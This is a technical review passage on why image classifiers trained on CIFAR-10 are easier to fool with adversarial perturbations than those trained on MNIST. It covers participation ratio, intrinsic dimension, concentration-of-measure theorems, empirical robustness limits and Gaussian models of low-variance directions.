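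The two curves therefore cross. The CIFAR-10 curve rises faster at first and then flattens into a long tail. Its first 512 components hold 98% of the variance, and the other 2,560 hold the rest.

### Participation ratio

The participation ratio summarises a whole spectrum in one number, without a cutoff such as 90%. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

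Dividing through by the total variance makes the formula easier to work with. If pᵢ is component i's share of the variance, then PR = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The four points in the plane from the first section had shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Their participation ratio is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22, which is closer to 1 than to 2 because the points span two dimensions but lie mostly along one.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a softer version of rank. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both measures equal n. If one of the n variances shrinks, the rank stays at n until that variance reaches zero, while the participation ratio falls gradually from n towards n − 1. The participation ratio never exceeds the rank.

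By this measure, photographs occupy few dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 10 for the images in each CIFAR-10 class, for example 10 for cats and 11 for trucks. The ratio was only about 20 for categories of scenes such as bedrooms, even though those photographs have many more pixels and are stored with 150,528 values each.

The ten shares listed above put MNIST's participation ratio between about 24 and 35. Their squares add up to 0.029, so the ratio is at most about 35. The remaining 51% of the variance lies in components that hold at most 2.4% each, so it adds at most 0.51 × 0.024 = 0.012 to the sum of squares, and the ratio is at least about 24. For CIFAR-10 as a whole, the first component alone holds about 29% of the variance, so the ratio is at most 1 / 0.29² ≈ 12. Digits thus have at least twice the participation ratio of photographs, which is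 the opposite of what the low-dimension explanation requires.

One published figure conflicts with this. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) gives a participation ratio of 260 ± 30 for individual CIFAR-10 classes. It also reports that 98 ± 20 components hold 90% of the variance in a class, but these two results can't both describe the same list of variances. If k components hold a share s of the variance, the sum of squares is smallest when they split it equally, so the participation ratio is at most k / s². With s = 0.9, the limit is 121 for k = 98 and only 146 for k = 118. The calculation may have used singular values where the formula calls for their squares, which would make the spectrum look much flatter. Whatever the cause, only the figure of about 10 fits the other measurements.

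The paper's figure of 98 components is more informative because it matches the number Melamed and colleagues found for the whole of CIFAR-10. Photographs of a single class therefore vary in about as many directions as photographs of all ten classes together, so most of the variance evidently has little to do with what is in the picture.

### Why a few directions dominate in photographs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, because most of the picture consists of surfaces, sky and shadow that change gradually. If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their principal components are the direction in which both brighten together, with a variance of 1.95, and the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens, with a variance of 0.05. The first carries 97.5% of the total variance, so one number, the pair's average brightness,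 describes both pixels almost completely.

A picture is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, each with a spatial frequency, the number of times the pattern repeats across the picture. If the statistics are similar in every part of the frame, these waves are approximately the principal components, and the variance along each one is the power at its frequency. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so each doubling of the frequency cuts the variance to about a quarter.

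The number of wave patterns also roughly quadruples each time the frequency doubles. The total variance in each band of frequencies therefore stays about the same, but it is shared among four times as many directions as in the band below. The resulting spectrum has a few very large values, for overall brightness and broad gradients, and a long tail of small ones for fine detail. Colour makes the spectrum steeper still, because red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together with the lighting.

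*On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025), a paper about a training algorithm, compared the singular values of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with those of a table of random numbers of the same size, 3,072 × 1,000. In the random table, the largest singular value should be less than four times the smallest. The photographs' singular values were far more unequal, and the paper found low-rank structure in MNIST too. In Prach and Lampert's figures for CIFAR-10, the first 16 components hold 4.5% of the variance each on average, and the last 1,024 hold about 0.00002% each. A typical singular value in the first group is therefore 480 times as large as a typical one in the last.

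Hénaff and colleagues found low-dimensional structure within small patches of photographs. This structure is a local form of the same regularity, and it helps explain why CIFAR-10 compresses so well.

Digits probably have a flatter spectrum because they lack the shared factors that dominate photographs, such as lighting and varied backgrounds. Resizing and centring also removed most of what would have been large variation in size and position. The remaining variation is mainly in where the strokes are placed. Strokes are thin and have sharp edges, so moving one sideways by its own width makes it cover an entirely different set of pixels. Describing all the places a stroke might go therefore takes many directions, none of them much more important than the rest.

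### Intrinsic dimension

Moving a stroke is one kind of change, even if it passes through many directions in pixel space. Singular values can't reflect this, but estimators of intrinsic dimension can, because they use only the distances between neighbouring images.

The most common method is maximum likelihood. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) summarises its central assumption: within a small ball of radius r around an image, the number of other images grows as r^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, and the method looks at k neighbours, the estimate at that image is

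d = 1 / [average of log(Tₖ / Tⱼ) for j = 1, …, k − 1].

The formula works because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In high-dimensional data, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore almost equally far away, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are small and the estimate is large. For example, if an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 8, 9 and 10, the logarithms of 10/8 and 10/9 are 0.22 and 0.11. Their average is 0.16, and the inverse of that gives an estimate of about 6. If the distances were 2, 6 and 10, the estimate would be about 0.9. To get one figure for a dataset, Pope and colleagues average the bracketed term over all the images and then take the inverse.

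For each point, the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) uses only the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 for 1/2^d of the points, which is half of them on a line but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues tested the maximum likelihood estimator on generated images. They used an image generator that turns 128 input numbers into a picture, varied only ten of those numbers, and fixed the rest at zero. The resulting set of dog pictures can have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled at around ten. In preliminary experiments, they found that TwoNN did not give reasonable estimates for some images.

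Their estimates for real datasets depend on the number of neighbours, but the order of these four does not:

| Neighbours used | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 26 | 43 |

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, found the same pattern. Their maximum-likelihood estimates were 13.4 for MNIST and 27.7 for CIFAR-10, and their TwoNN estimates were 14.9 and 31.7. By maximum likelihood, every digit also had a lower estimate than every CIFAR-10 class. The digits ranged from 9.7 for the 1s to 15.7 for the 8s, and the CIFAR-10 classes from 18.3 for airplanes to 24.4 for trucks.

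Dimension can also be estimated from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as a dataset grows. In d dimensions, this distance falls in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n images, so halving it takes 2^d times as many images. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) estimated a dimension of about 15 for MNIST in this way, and Prach and Lampert estimated about 28 for CIFAR-10. At those values, halving the distance would take about 33,000 times as many digits or 270 million times as many photographs. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites earlier estimates of about 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

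The order of the estimates is more reliable than their exact values. Salvatore and colleagues estimated a TwoNN dimension of 23 for the trucks in CIFAR-10, while Haldar and colleagues got 29 with a method of the same name. Salvatore and colleagues also warn that TwoNN underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples is exponential in the dimension. This affects CIFAR-10 more than MNIST because CIFAR-10 has a higher dimension and slightly fewer images, so the true difference between the datasets may be larger than estimated.

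Unlike rank, these estimates depend very little on how many pixels an image has. Haldar and colleagues measured ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels on a side. The number of pixel values rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while the maximum-likelihood estimate rose from 20.9 to 22.8. Pope and colleagues resized images from four datasets to 32 × 32 pixels with three channels, the format of the 2021 experiment, and took random pairs of classes from each. At one setting they found 9.8 dimensions for MNIST, 11.6 for SVHN, 15.9 for CIFAR-10 and 19.8 for ImageNet. Digits still have fewer dimensions when the format is the same, though the gap is smaller than in the full datasets.

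One of Haldar and colleagues' three methods, local principal component analysis, reverses the order, giving 38 dimensions for MNIST and only 9 for CIFAR-10. It gave every digit except 1 a higher dimension than every class of photographs. The version they cite, by Fukunaga and Olsen, counts the principal components whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest component's. That rule gives a low count to a dataset with one dominant direction. If the cutoff were 5%, a component of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset would need about 1.5% of the total variance to count, because the first component holds 29%. A component of MNIST would need only about 0.5%. The result agrees with the participation ratio, probably because both reflect how steeply the variance falls across components more than the number of ways in which an image can vary.

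### Which version of the claim survives?

Digits are lower-dimensional than photographs in the sense that they have about half as many independent ways of varying. Every estimate based on distances between neighbours supports this. A person writing a 7 can change its slant, its proportions, the curve of its strokes and a few other things. A photograph of a truck can vary in all the ways a scene can, though most of these change the pixel values much less than lighting does.

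Kunhardt and colleagues' claim was about flat subspaces, and the evidence for it is much weaker. They were right that CIFAR-10 has more nonzero singular values, but the extra ones belong to directions with almost no variance. They were right about compression only when the number of components is large, and then by a modest margin. Measured by participation ratio, the CIFAR-10 photographs are lower-dimensional than the MNIST digits.

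The low-dimension explanation is stronger when stated in terms of intrinsic dimension, but even then SVHN is hard to explain. Its intrinsic dimension is about midway between those of MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet a standard SVHN network was roughly as easy to fool as a CIFAR-10 network. The explanation also needs a reason why fewer dimensions would make a network harder to fool, but the theories of Melamed and colleagues and of Haldar and colleagues predict that directions the data leave unused make it easier to fool.

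## Does the spread of the data limit how robust any classifier can be?

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the images of a class are spread widely enough through pixel space, every classifier is easy to fool on them. The theorem could explain why fewer dimensions should help, since the best possible classifier may be more robust for digits than for photographs if digits are less spread out. But real images of both kinds are far less spread out than the theorem requires, and direct estimates of the limit on robustness are well above what existing CIFAR-10 networks achieve.

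### Why most points lie near an edge

A simple classifier could label an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above one half and "dark" otherwise. If images have 3,072 pixel values, each picked at random between 0 and 1, each label covers half of all possible images, yet nearly every image lies close to the boundary. A single pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.289, but the variations mostly cancel out over so many pixels, so the average has a standard deviation of only 0.289/√3,072 = 0.0052. An attacker can therefore switch the label of a typical image by shifting every pixel by about 0.0052. That change has an l2 norm of about 0.29, while two random images are typically 22.6 apart.

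Adding pixels doesn't change the distance of 0.29 to the boundary. The average pixel value gets closer to one half, but shifting every pixel by a given amount moves the image farther, by the same factor. But the distance between random images keeps growing, so the boundary gets closer relative to the size of the space.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any region that fills at least half of the space, whatever the region's shape. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the least a region of a given size can grow when you add all the points within some distance of it. The best-known example is that a sphere has the smallest surface area of any shape with the same volume.

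Researchers in this field use the word "concentration" in two nearly opposite senses. Xiong and colleagues mean concentration of measure when they report that highly concentrated datasets are inevitably non-robust. Other researchers call a class concentrated when its images occupy a tiny part of the space, which is good for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call such a class "localised", which avoids the confusion.

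### The theorem

The set of all possible images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a cube in n dimensions with a volume of 1. Let U be the peak density of a class within this cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over 1% of it has U = 100. The theorem applies to any class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, which with ten classes must be true of at least nine. For a random image from such a class, the chance that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an l2 change of at most ε would fool it, is at least

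1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published theorem has exp(−2πε²) instead. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a typo and that the proof gives the weaker version above. The argument has four steps:

1. Images to which the classifier gives some other label fill at least half of the cube.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a share δ = exp(−πε²) / (2πε) of the cube lies within ε of those images.
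3. A safe image is one that the classifier gets right and that has no other label within ε. All safe images must lie in the remaining share δ.
4. The density of the class never exceeds U, so at most U × δ of its images can be safe.

At ε = 1, δ is about 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the images in a class with U = 1 would be misclassified or have an adversarial example. The guarantee disappears once U passes about 145. With the misprinted exponent, the percentage would be 99.97% and the limit on U would be 3,365.

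Either threshold is very easy to pass in high dimensions. If each of 3,072 pixel values stayed within 99.84% of its range, the class would occupy less than 1% of the cube (0.9984³⁰⁷²), and U would be around 140.

The theorem is also weak for the l-infinity norm, which researchers usually use to measure the difference in robustness between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula is the same, but only budgets well below 1 are of interest, and at 8/255 it guarantees nothing even when U = 1. This is because a classifier can depend on a single pixel. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change all the other pixels too, but that doesn't help, because the attacker still has to move that one pixel past the threshold. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions grow nearly as slowly as their l-infinity bound allows, so a better proof could not improve the bound much.

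### Real images are too localised for the theorem

The theorem places no useful limit on robustness for MNIST. Since 65 MNIST pixels are always blank, the data have no width in those directions, so their volume is zero and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, and then attacking the noisy images. The theorem then applies in principle, but U is still enormous. Suppose the noise lets each of the 65 pixels vary over a hundredth of its range. The data then fill at most 0.01⁶⁵ of the cube, so U is at least 10¹³⁰. The theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.7, whereas FAB fooled the standard MNIST network with an average l2 change of 1.00.

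This is one theory in which the number of nonzero singular values matters. Volume is the product of the data's widths in every direction, so a width of zero in any direction makes the volume zero. Digits should therefore have an advantage over photographs, which vary at least slightly in nearly all directions.

That slight variation is still not enough to make the theorem useful for photographs. Prach and Lampert's figures for CIFAR-10 give a lower bound on U, because a Gaussian is the most spread-out distribution for given variances. A pixel value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so their figures imply that at least one class has U above 10¹⁴⁰⁰. For that class, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is more than 30, but an l2 budget of 27.7 is already enough for an attacker to turn every CIFAR-10 image into a uniform grey square.

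Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the same thing for photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they found the smallest box that contained all its images, with sides along the principal components, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). At 32 × 32 pixels, the average λ ranged from 0.80 to 1.28 across the three datasets. The theorem guarantees something only if π times the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly λ. Their attacks typically needed a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less, which is more than 2,000 times too small to meet that condition. The volumes are rough, because the researchers had to add flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies to get more images than dimensions, but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

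*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that localisation is necessary for robustness. If a classifier resists nearly all attacks of size ε, at least one class must have most of its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Localisation isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. If the regions are also more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists, which gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region. Robustness therefore depends on the distance between classes as well as the space each one fills, and the singular values of the whole dataset don't reveal that distance.

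*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, similarly treats the concentration argument as a warning about geometry, one that probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

### Digits with more pixels

Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged MNIST digits without adding detail by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the ambient dimension by b². They proved that the l2 limit on robustness grows by a factor of exactly b. If changes of size ε can fool every MNIST classifier on some share of the images, changes of size bε can fool every classifier of the enlarged images on at least the same share. The reverse is also true.

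The proof converts each kind of classifier into the other. A large-image classifier can classify a small image once the image is enlarged. Enlarging copies each pixel's change b² times, which multiplies the change's l2 norm by b. If the large-image classifier could resist changes of size bε, the combination would resist changes of size ε on the original digits. A small-image classifier can classify a large image once each block of pixels is averaged, which reduces a change of size bε to one of size ε or less.

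Doubling the width and height of the digits therefore doubles the l2 limit, but it also doubles the distances between the images, so the limit stays the same relative to those distances. The l-infinity limit doesn't change at all, because copying a pixel doesn't alter the largest change and averaging can't increase it. Copying a grey image into three colour channels, as in the 2021 experiment, leaves the l-infinity limit unchanged for the same reason.

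After standard training, actual networks were much easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals. Since the theorem shows that equally good classifiers exist, Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the training process. After adversarial training, the l2 change needed to fool the networks roughly doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112. They took this as a sign that these networks were close to the limit, but the evidence is weak because networks that reached only half of the limit at every size would show the same doubling.

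Their most useful comparison is between digits at 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were still far easier to fool with l2 perturbations, with or without adversarial training. The number of pixel values therefore can't explain the difference, which agrees with the 2021 study.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to "complexity", arguing that photographs are more spread out and so have a lower U and a lower limit on robustness. They did not measure U for either dataset. They point out that neighbouring pixels are less correlated in CIFAR-10, but about half of the neighbouring pixels in the enlarged digits are exact copies. More importantly, U is so large for both datasets that the theorem guarantees nothing at the budgets in question, so a difference in U doesn't predict which dataset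 will be harder to defend.

### Do more dimensions make ordinary networks easier to fool?

Extra pixels can still make the networks people train easier to fool, even if they don't change the limit on how robust any classifier can be. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that for nearly all standard designs, an untrained network's vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

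Their argument corrects the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues, which keeps the average weight fixed, so that the attacker's effect grows in direct proportion to n. In practice, programmers start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, usually about 1/√n in size, to keep its outputs on the same scale. Under an l-infinity attack, the effects of n pixels then add up to n × 1/√n = √n. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both standard and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually vanished as the penalty on large slopes increased.

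By this rule, moving from 784 to 3,072 inputs should make a network about twice as easy to fool. That is much less than the elevenfold l-infinity difference measured with FAB between standard networks for the two datasets. The rule predicts no difference in the 2021 study, where the inputs were the same size. This fits one of the study's results, that ResNet50 was about equally robust on both datasets early in training.

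Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also reject the idea that the data cause the vulnerability. They argue that images don't fill the cube and that their distribution becomes more peaked as resolution rises, so extra pixels should help a good classifier. A more recent paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), likewise looks for the weakness in the network, applying isoperimetry to convolutional networks with random weights.

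The attacks in the 2026 study support this view, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. They trained networks on the same pictures at several resolutions and took the most robust network at each one. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. Because the number of pixel values rose 39-fold, the total l2 change increased, by factors of roughly 2.7 and 1.3. But a classifier could shrink each large picture to 64 × 64 first, and by the same reasoning as for enlarged digits, that should increase the l2 change needed about sixfold. The spread of the data therefore can't explain why the networks gained so much less than this from the extra pixels.

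Amsaleg and colleagues claimed instead, in 2017, that vulnerability grows with intrinsic dimension. This would better support the low-dimension explanation, because photographs have about twice the intrinsic dimension of digits. Distances between neighbours suggest why the claim might be true. In d dimensions, an image's hundredth-nearest neighbour is typically about 100^(1/d) times as far away as its nearest. That makes it about 43% further away in 13 dimensions, roughly the estimate for MNIST, but only 18% further in 28, roughly the estimate for CIFAR-10. In higher dimensions, a smaller move relative to these distances can therefore change which training image is nearest. This reasoning applies directly to a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, but neural networks don't work that way. Even with such a classifier, the move won't change the label if the neighbours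 all share it.

### Estimating the limit from real images

Researchers have also tried to estimate the limit from the images themselves, without assuming anything about U. This requires a slightly different definition of an adversarial example. In the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, any nearby change of label counts, even if the image really has changed class, so the bright-or-dark classifier is vulnerable although it is never wrong. In the estimates, a perturbed image counts only if the classifier mislabels it, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

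A classifier's error region is the set of all images it gets wrong. An attacker who can change an image by up to ε can cause an error on any image within ε of that region. The share of images at risk is therefore the share inside the error region after it is expanded by ε in every direction. Among classifiers with a 5% error rate, for example, the most robust is the one whose expanded error region contains the fewest images. Researchers estimate the limit on robustness by searching for such a region.

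The search behind each estimate can't cover every possible shape, so a better region than the one it finds may exist. Apart from sampling error, the true limit is therefore at least as high as each estimate. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates whether vulnerable regions exist from whether an attack can reach them, and these estimates concern only the regions.

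In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) placed the error region in the sparse outer parts of the data. For l-infinity attacks, they grouped the images in the densest areas into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On MNIST, a region containing about 1% of the test images grew to contain 7.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a region containing about 6% grew to contain 18.1% at a budget of 8/255.

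They then compared these regions with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues at roughly equal clean error rates. On MNIST, the best region put 8.3% of images at risk, and attacks on the network succeeded on 10.7%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 29.2% and 53.0%. The digit network seemed almost as robust as the data allowed, while the photograph network fell well short of that limit.

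Two years later, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) removed that impression with a better search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched over half-spaces, each of which contains everything on one side of a flat cut through pixel space. The distance from an image to a half-space has an exact formula, so the growth is easy to calculate. For the direction of the cut, they tried each principal component and versions of it with the entries raised to various powers. On artificial Gaussian data, where the correct answer was 26.0%, their method gave 26.4% and the 2019 method gave 89.8%.

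The table shows the share of test images in the error region before and after the region grows. The 2019 regions started at slightly different sizes, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable.

| Dataset | Budget | Half-space: before | Half-space: after | 2019 method: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.22% | 1.35% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% | 7.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5.24% | 8.01% | 17.46% |
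| SVHN | 0.01 | 5.23% | 5.56% | 10.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% | 28.83% |

Concentration of measure does not prevent a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 5% error rate from having a robust accuracy above 93.7% against perturbations of up to 8/255. The best network in the RobustBench ranking reaches 73.7%. For MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the corresponding figure is about 98%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing networks are vulnerable on these datasets.

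The estimates differ in the direction that the low-dimension explanation predicts. The error region grew by about 40% of its original size at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and at only about a fifth of that budget, 16/255 (0.063), on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the MNIST region started much smaller, but the Fashion-MNIST region started at the same size as the CIFAR-10 one and also needed a much larger budget to grow by that much. The limits may therefore differ between the datasets. But growth of 40% on CIFAR-10 puts only another 2% of images at risk, while a standard network loses nearly all its accuracy at a far smaller budget.

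Prescott and colleagues also proved a result for Gaussian data that bears directly on singular values. If s is the standard deviation along the first principal component, an error region with a share α of the data must grow under an l2 budget of ε to at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A half-space cut across the first principal component grows by exactly this amount. For example, with α = 5%, s = 5 and ε = 0.5, the region grows only to 6.1%. No other singular value appears in the formula. Adding a thousand directions with small variances, or removing them, would leave the limit the same. For Gaussian data, then, the number of nonzero singular values has no effect on this limit, and greater spread along the first component makes it higher.

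### Errors that no real classifier would make

The half-space estimates allow a classifier to make its mistakes anywhere, which is unrealistic. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates the problem with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The error region that grows most slowly is at the edge of one cluster farthest from the other. The images there are the easiest to classify, and a trained network would more likely make mistakes near the boundary between the clusters, where an error region takes in more images as it grows.

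To get a more realistic limit, they used labels that many people had given to the CIFAR-10 test images. They defined an image's label uncertainty as 1, minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% of people agree with the official label "cat" and 30% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. The average was below 0.1 across all the test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 among those that the robust networks in RobustBench got wrong, so networks tend to fail on images that people find ambiguous.

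Zhang and Evans then searched only for error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82% for classifiers with 8% clean error. They suggest that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability of robustly trained networks than concentration of measure does. The best network at the time reached 66%, so even the stricter limit left 16 points unexplained.

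The record has since risen by almost 8 points, roughly halving the remaining gap. The study has no matching estimate for MNIST because the method needs labels from several people for each image. Ambiguity could therefore lower the limit more for photographs than for digits, but that difference would come from the labels, so the singular values of the images can't capture it.

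## How do small singular values affect what a classifier learns?

A small singular value can make a network easier to fool if its direction helps tell the classes apart. A classifier trained only for accuracy gives such a direction a large weight, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer by changing the input slightly along that direction. Prach and Lampert found that the low-variance directions of CIFAR-10 hold a great deal of information about the classes. They did not run the same test on MNIST, so it is still an open question whether digits have less of this weakness.

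### Two classes with Gaussian spread

The simplest model has two equally common classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. One class is centred at +m and the other at −m, and both have the same covariance. If the coordinates are the principal components of the variation within a class, they vary independently within each class. Coordinate i then has a mean of +mᵢ or −mᵢ and a variance of vᵢ.

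The most accurate classifier picks whichever class makes the image more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

Σ [(xᵢ + mᵢ)² − (xᵢ − mᵢ)²] / (2vᵢ) = Σ 2mᵢxᵢ / vᵢ.

Only the sign of this sum matters, so the factor of 2 can go. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight

wᵢ = mᵢ / vᵢ

and answers according to the sign of the total. Dividing by the variance is what makes narrow directions so influential.

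Let A be the sum of mᵢ²/vᵢ over all coordinates. For images of the positive class, the total has mean and variance both equal to A, so the accuracy is Φ(√A), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is A divided by the Euclidean length of the weights.

With a single direction, these formulas reduce to an accuracy of Φ(mᵢ/√vᵢ) and a distance of mᵢ. Accuracy depends on how far apart the class means are relative to the spread within each class, but the distance an attacker must cover depends only on the separation between the means. The variance of the whole dataset along the direction is vᵢ + mᵢ², so if its singular value is small, mᵢ must be small too. A classifier may be able to identify the class almost perfectly from such a direction, but an attacker can always cancel that signal with a small change to the input.

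If m = (1, 0.1) and the standard deviations are 1 in a wide direction and 0.05 in a narrow one, the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. A is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives an accuracy of Φ(2.24) = 98.7%, but the distance to the boundary is only 5/√1,601 = 0.125. A classifier that uses only the wide direction is less accurate, but its distance to the boundary is eight times as large. The last column of the table shows the accuracy when an attacker can change the input by up to 0.25 in l2 norm.

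| Class means | Directions used | Accuracy | Distance to boundary | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±(1, 0.1) | Both | 98.7% | 0.125 | 1.3% |
| ±(1, 0.1) | Wide only | 84.1% | 1 | 77.3% |
| ±(3, 0) | Both | 99.9% | 3 | 99.7% |

In the last row, the spread within each class is the same as before, but the classes differ only in the wide direction. The most accurate classifier gives the narrow direction a weight of zero and is also very robust. All three rows describe data with two nonzero singular values, but the information about the class lies in different parts of the spectrum.

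Adding a thousand narrow directions with no class information would not change this ideal classifier. A real classifier, however, has to estimate m from n training images, and its estimate of mᵢ is typically off by √(vᵢ/n). Dividing by vᵢ turns that into an error of 1/√(n·vᵢ) in the weight, which is largest for the narrowest directions. More small singular values can therefore produce more spurious weights, unless something in the training keeps the weights small.

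### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The conflict in the example disappears if every direction has the same variance. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that for two such Gaussian classes, if equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust to l2 attacks. An attack with budget ε lowers the best achievable accuracy as much as moving each class mean towards the other by ε. For example, with a distance of 1 and a budget of 0.25, accuracy falls from Φ(1) to Φ(0.75), as in the table.

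They found a conflict when one class is more common than the other, because the best robust classifier then misclassifies more of the rarer class. This should hardly matter here, since the classes are equal in size in CIFAR-10 and nearly equal in MNIST. Unequal variances are the more relevant source of conflict.

In the example with means of ±(1, 0.1), the most accurate classifier gives the narrow direction 40 times the weight of the wide one. The classifier that does best against attacks with an l2 budget of 0.25 gives it only about 0.43 times the weight, and correctly classifies about 85% of unaltered images and 78% of attacked ones. Adversarial training necessarily loses most of the accuracy that the narrow direction provides.

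*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) reports a matching result for linear classifiers trained on Gaussian data. With enough data, adversarial training makes no difference if all directions have the same variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack. It begins to matter when some directions are more robust than others.

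Training time also affects how much weight narrow directions get. When gradient descent fits a linear classifier by least squares, it learns each principal component at a rate proportional to that component's variance. In the example, the smaller component of the pooled data takes about 270 times as long to learn as the larger one. A network may therefore rely on high-variance directions at first and learn the narrow, fragile ones later.

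This would fit what Kunhardt and colleagues found: their one-hidden-layer network became less robust during training on CIFAR-10, but slightly more robust during training on MNIST. They did not look at which directions the networks used, so the match is only suggestive.

### Low-variance directions in photographs

Prach and Lampert tested whether real photographs resemble the example. They computed the principal components of CIFAR-10, removed some of them from every training and test image, and turned the result back into pictures. They then trained two networks on each version, one for ordinary accuracy and one for robustness.

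The robust networks were 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their list of class scores never changes by more than the image does, measured by Euclidean length. If the top score leads the next by more than √2 × ε, no perturbation of size ε can reverse their order. (The factor is √2 because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers one score and raises the other.) A network's certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly with such a lead. Its true robust accuracy is at least that high, regardless of the attack.

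The budget was an l2 change of 36/255, or about 0.141. This is small, since FAB needed an average change of 0.21 to fool a standard CIFAR-10 network.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy, standard network | Certified robust accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
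| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone classified 85% of test images correctly. The robust network reached 9%, slightly less than it would have scored by giving every image the same label. Even the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, were enough for 39% ordinary accuracy, about four times chance.

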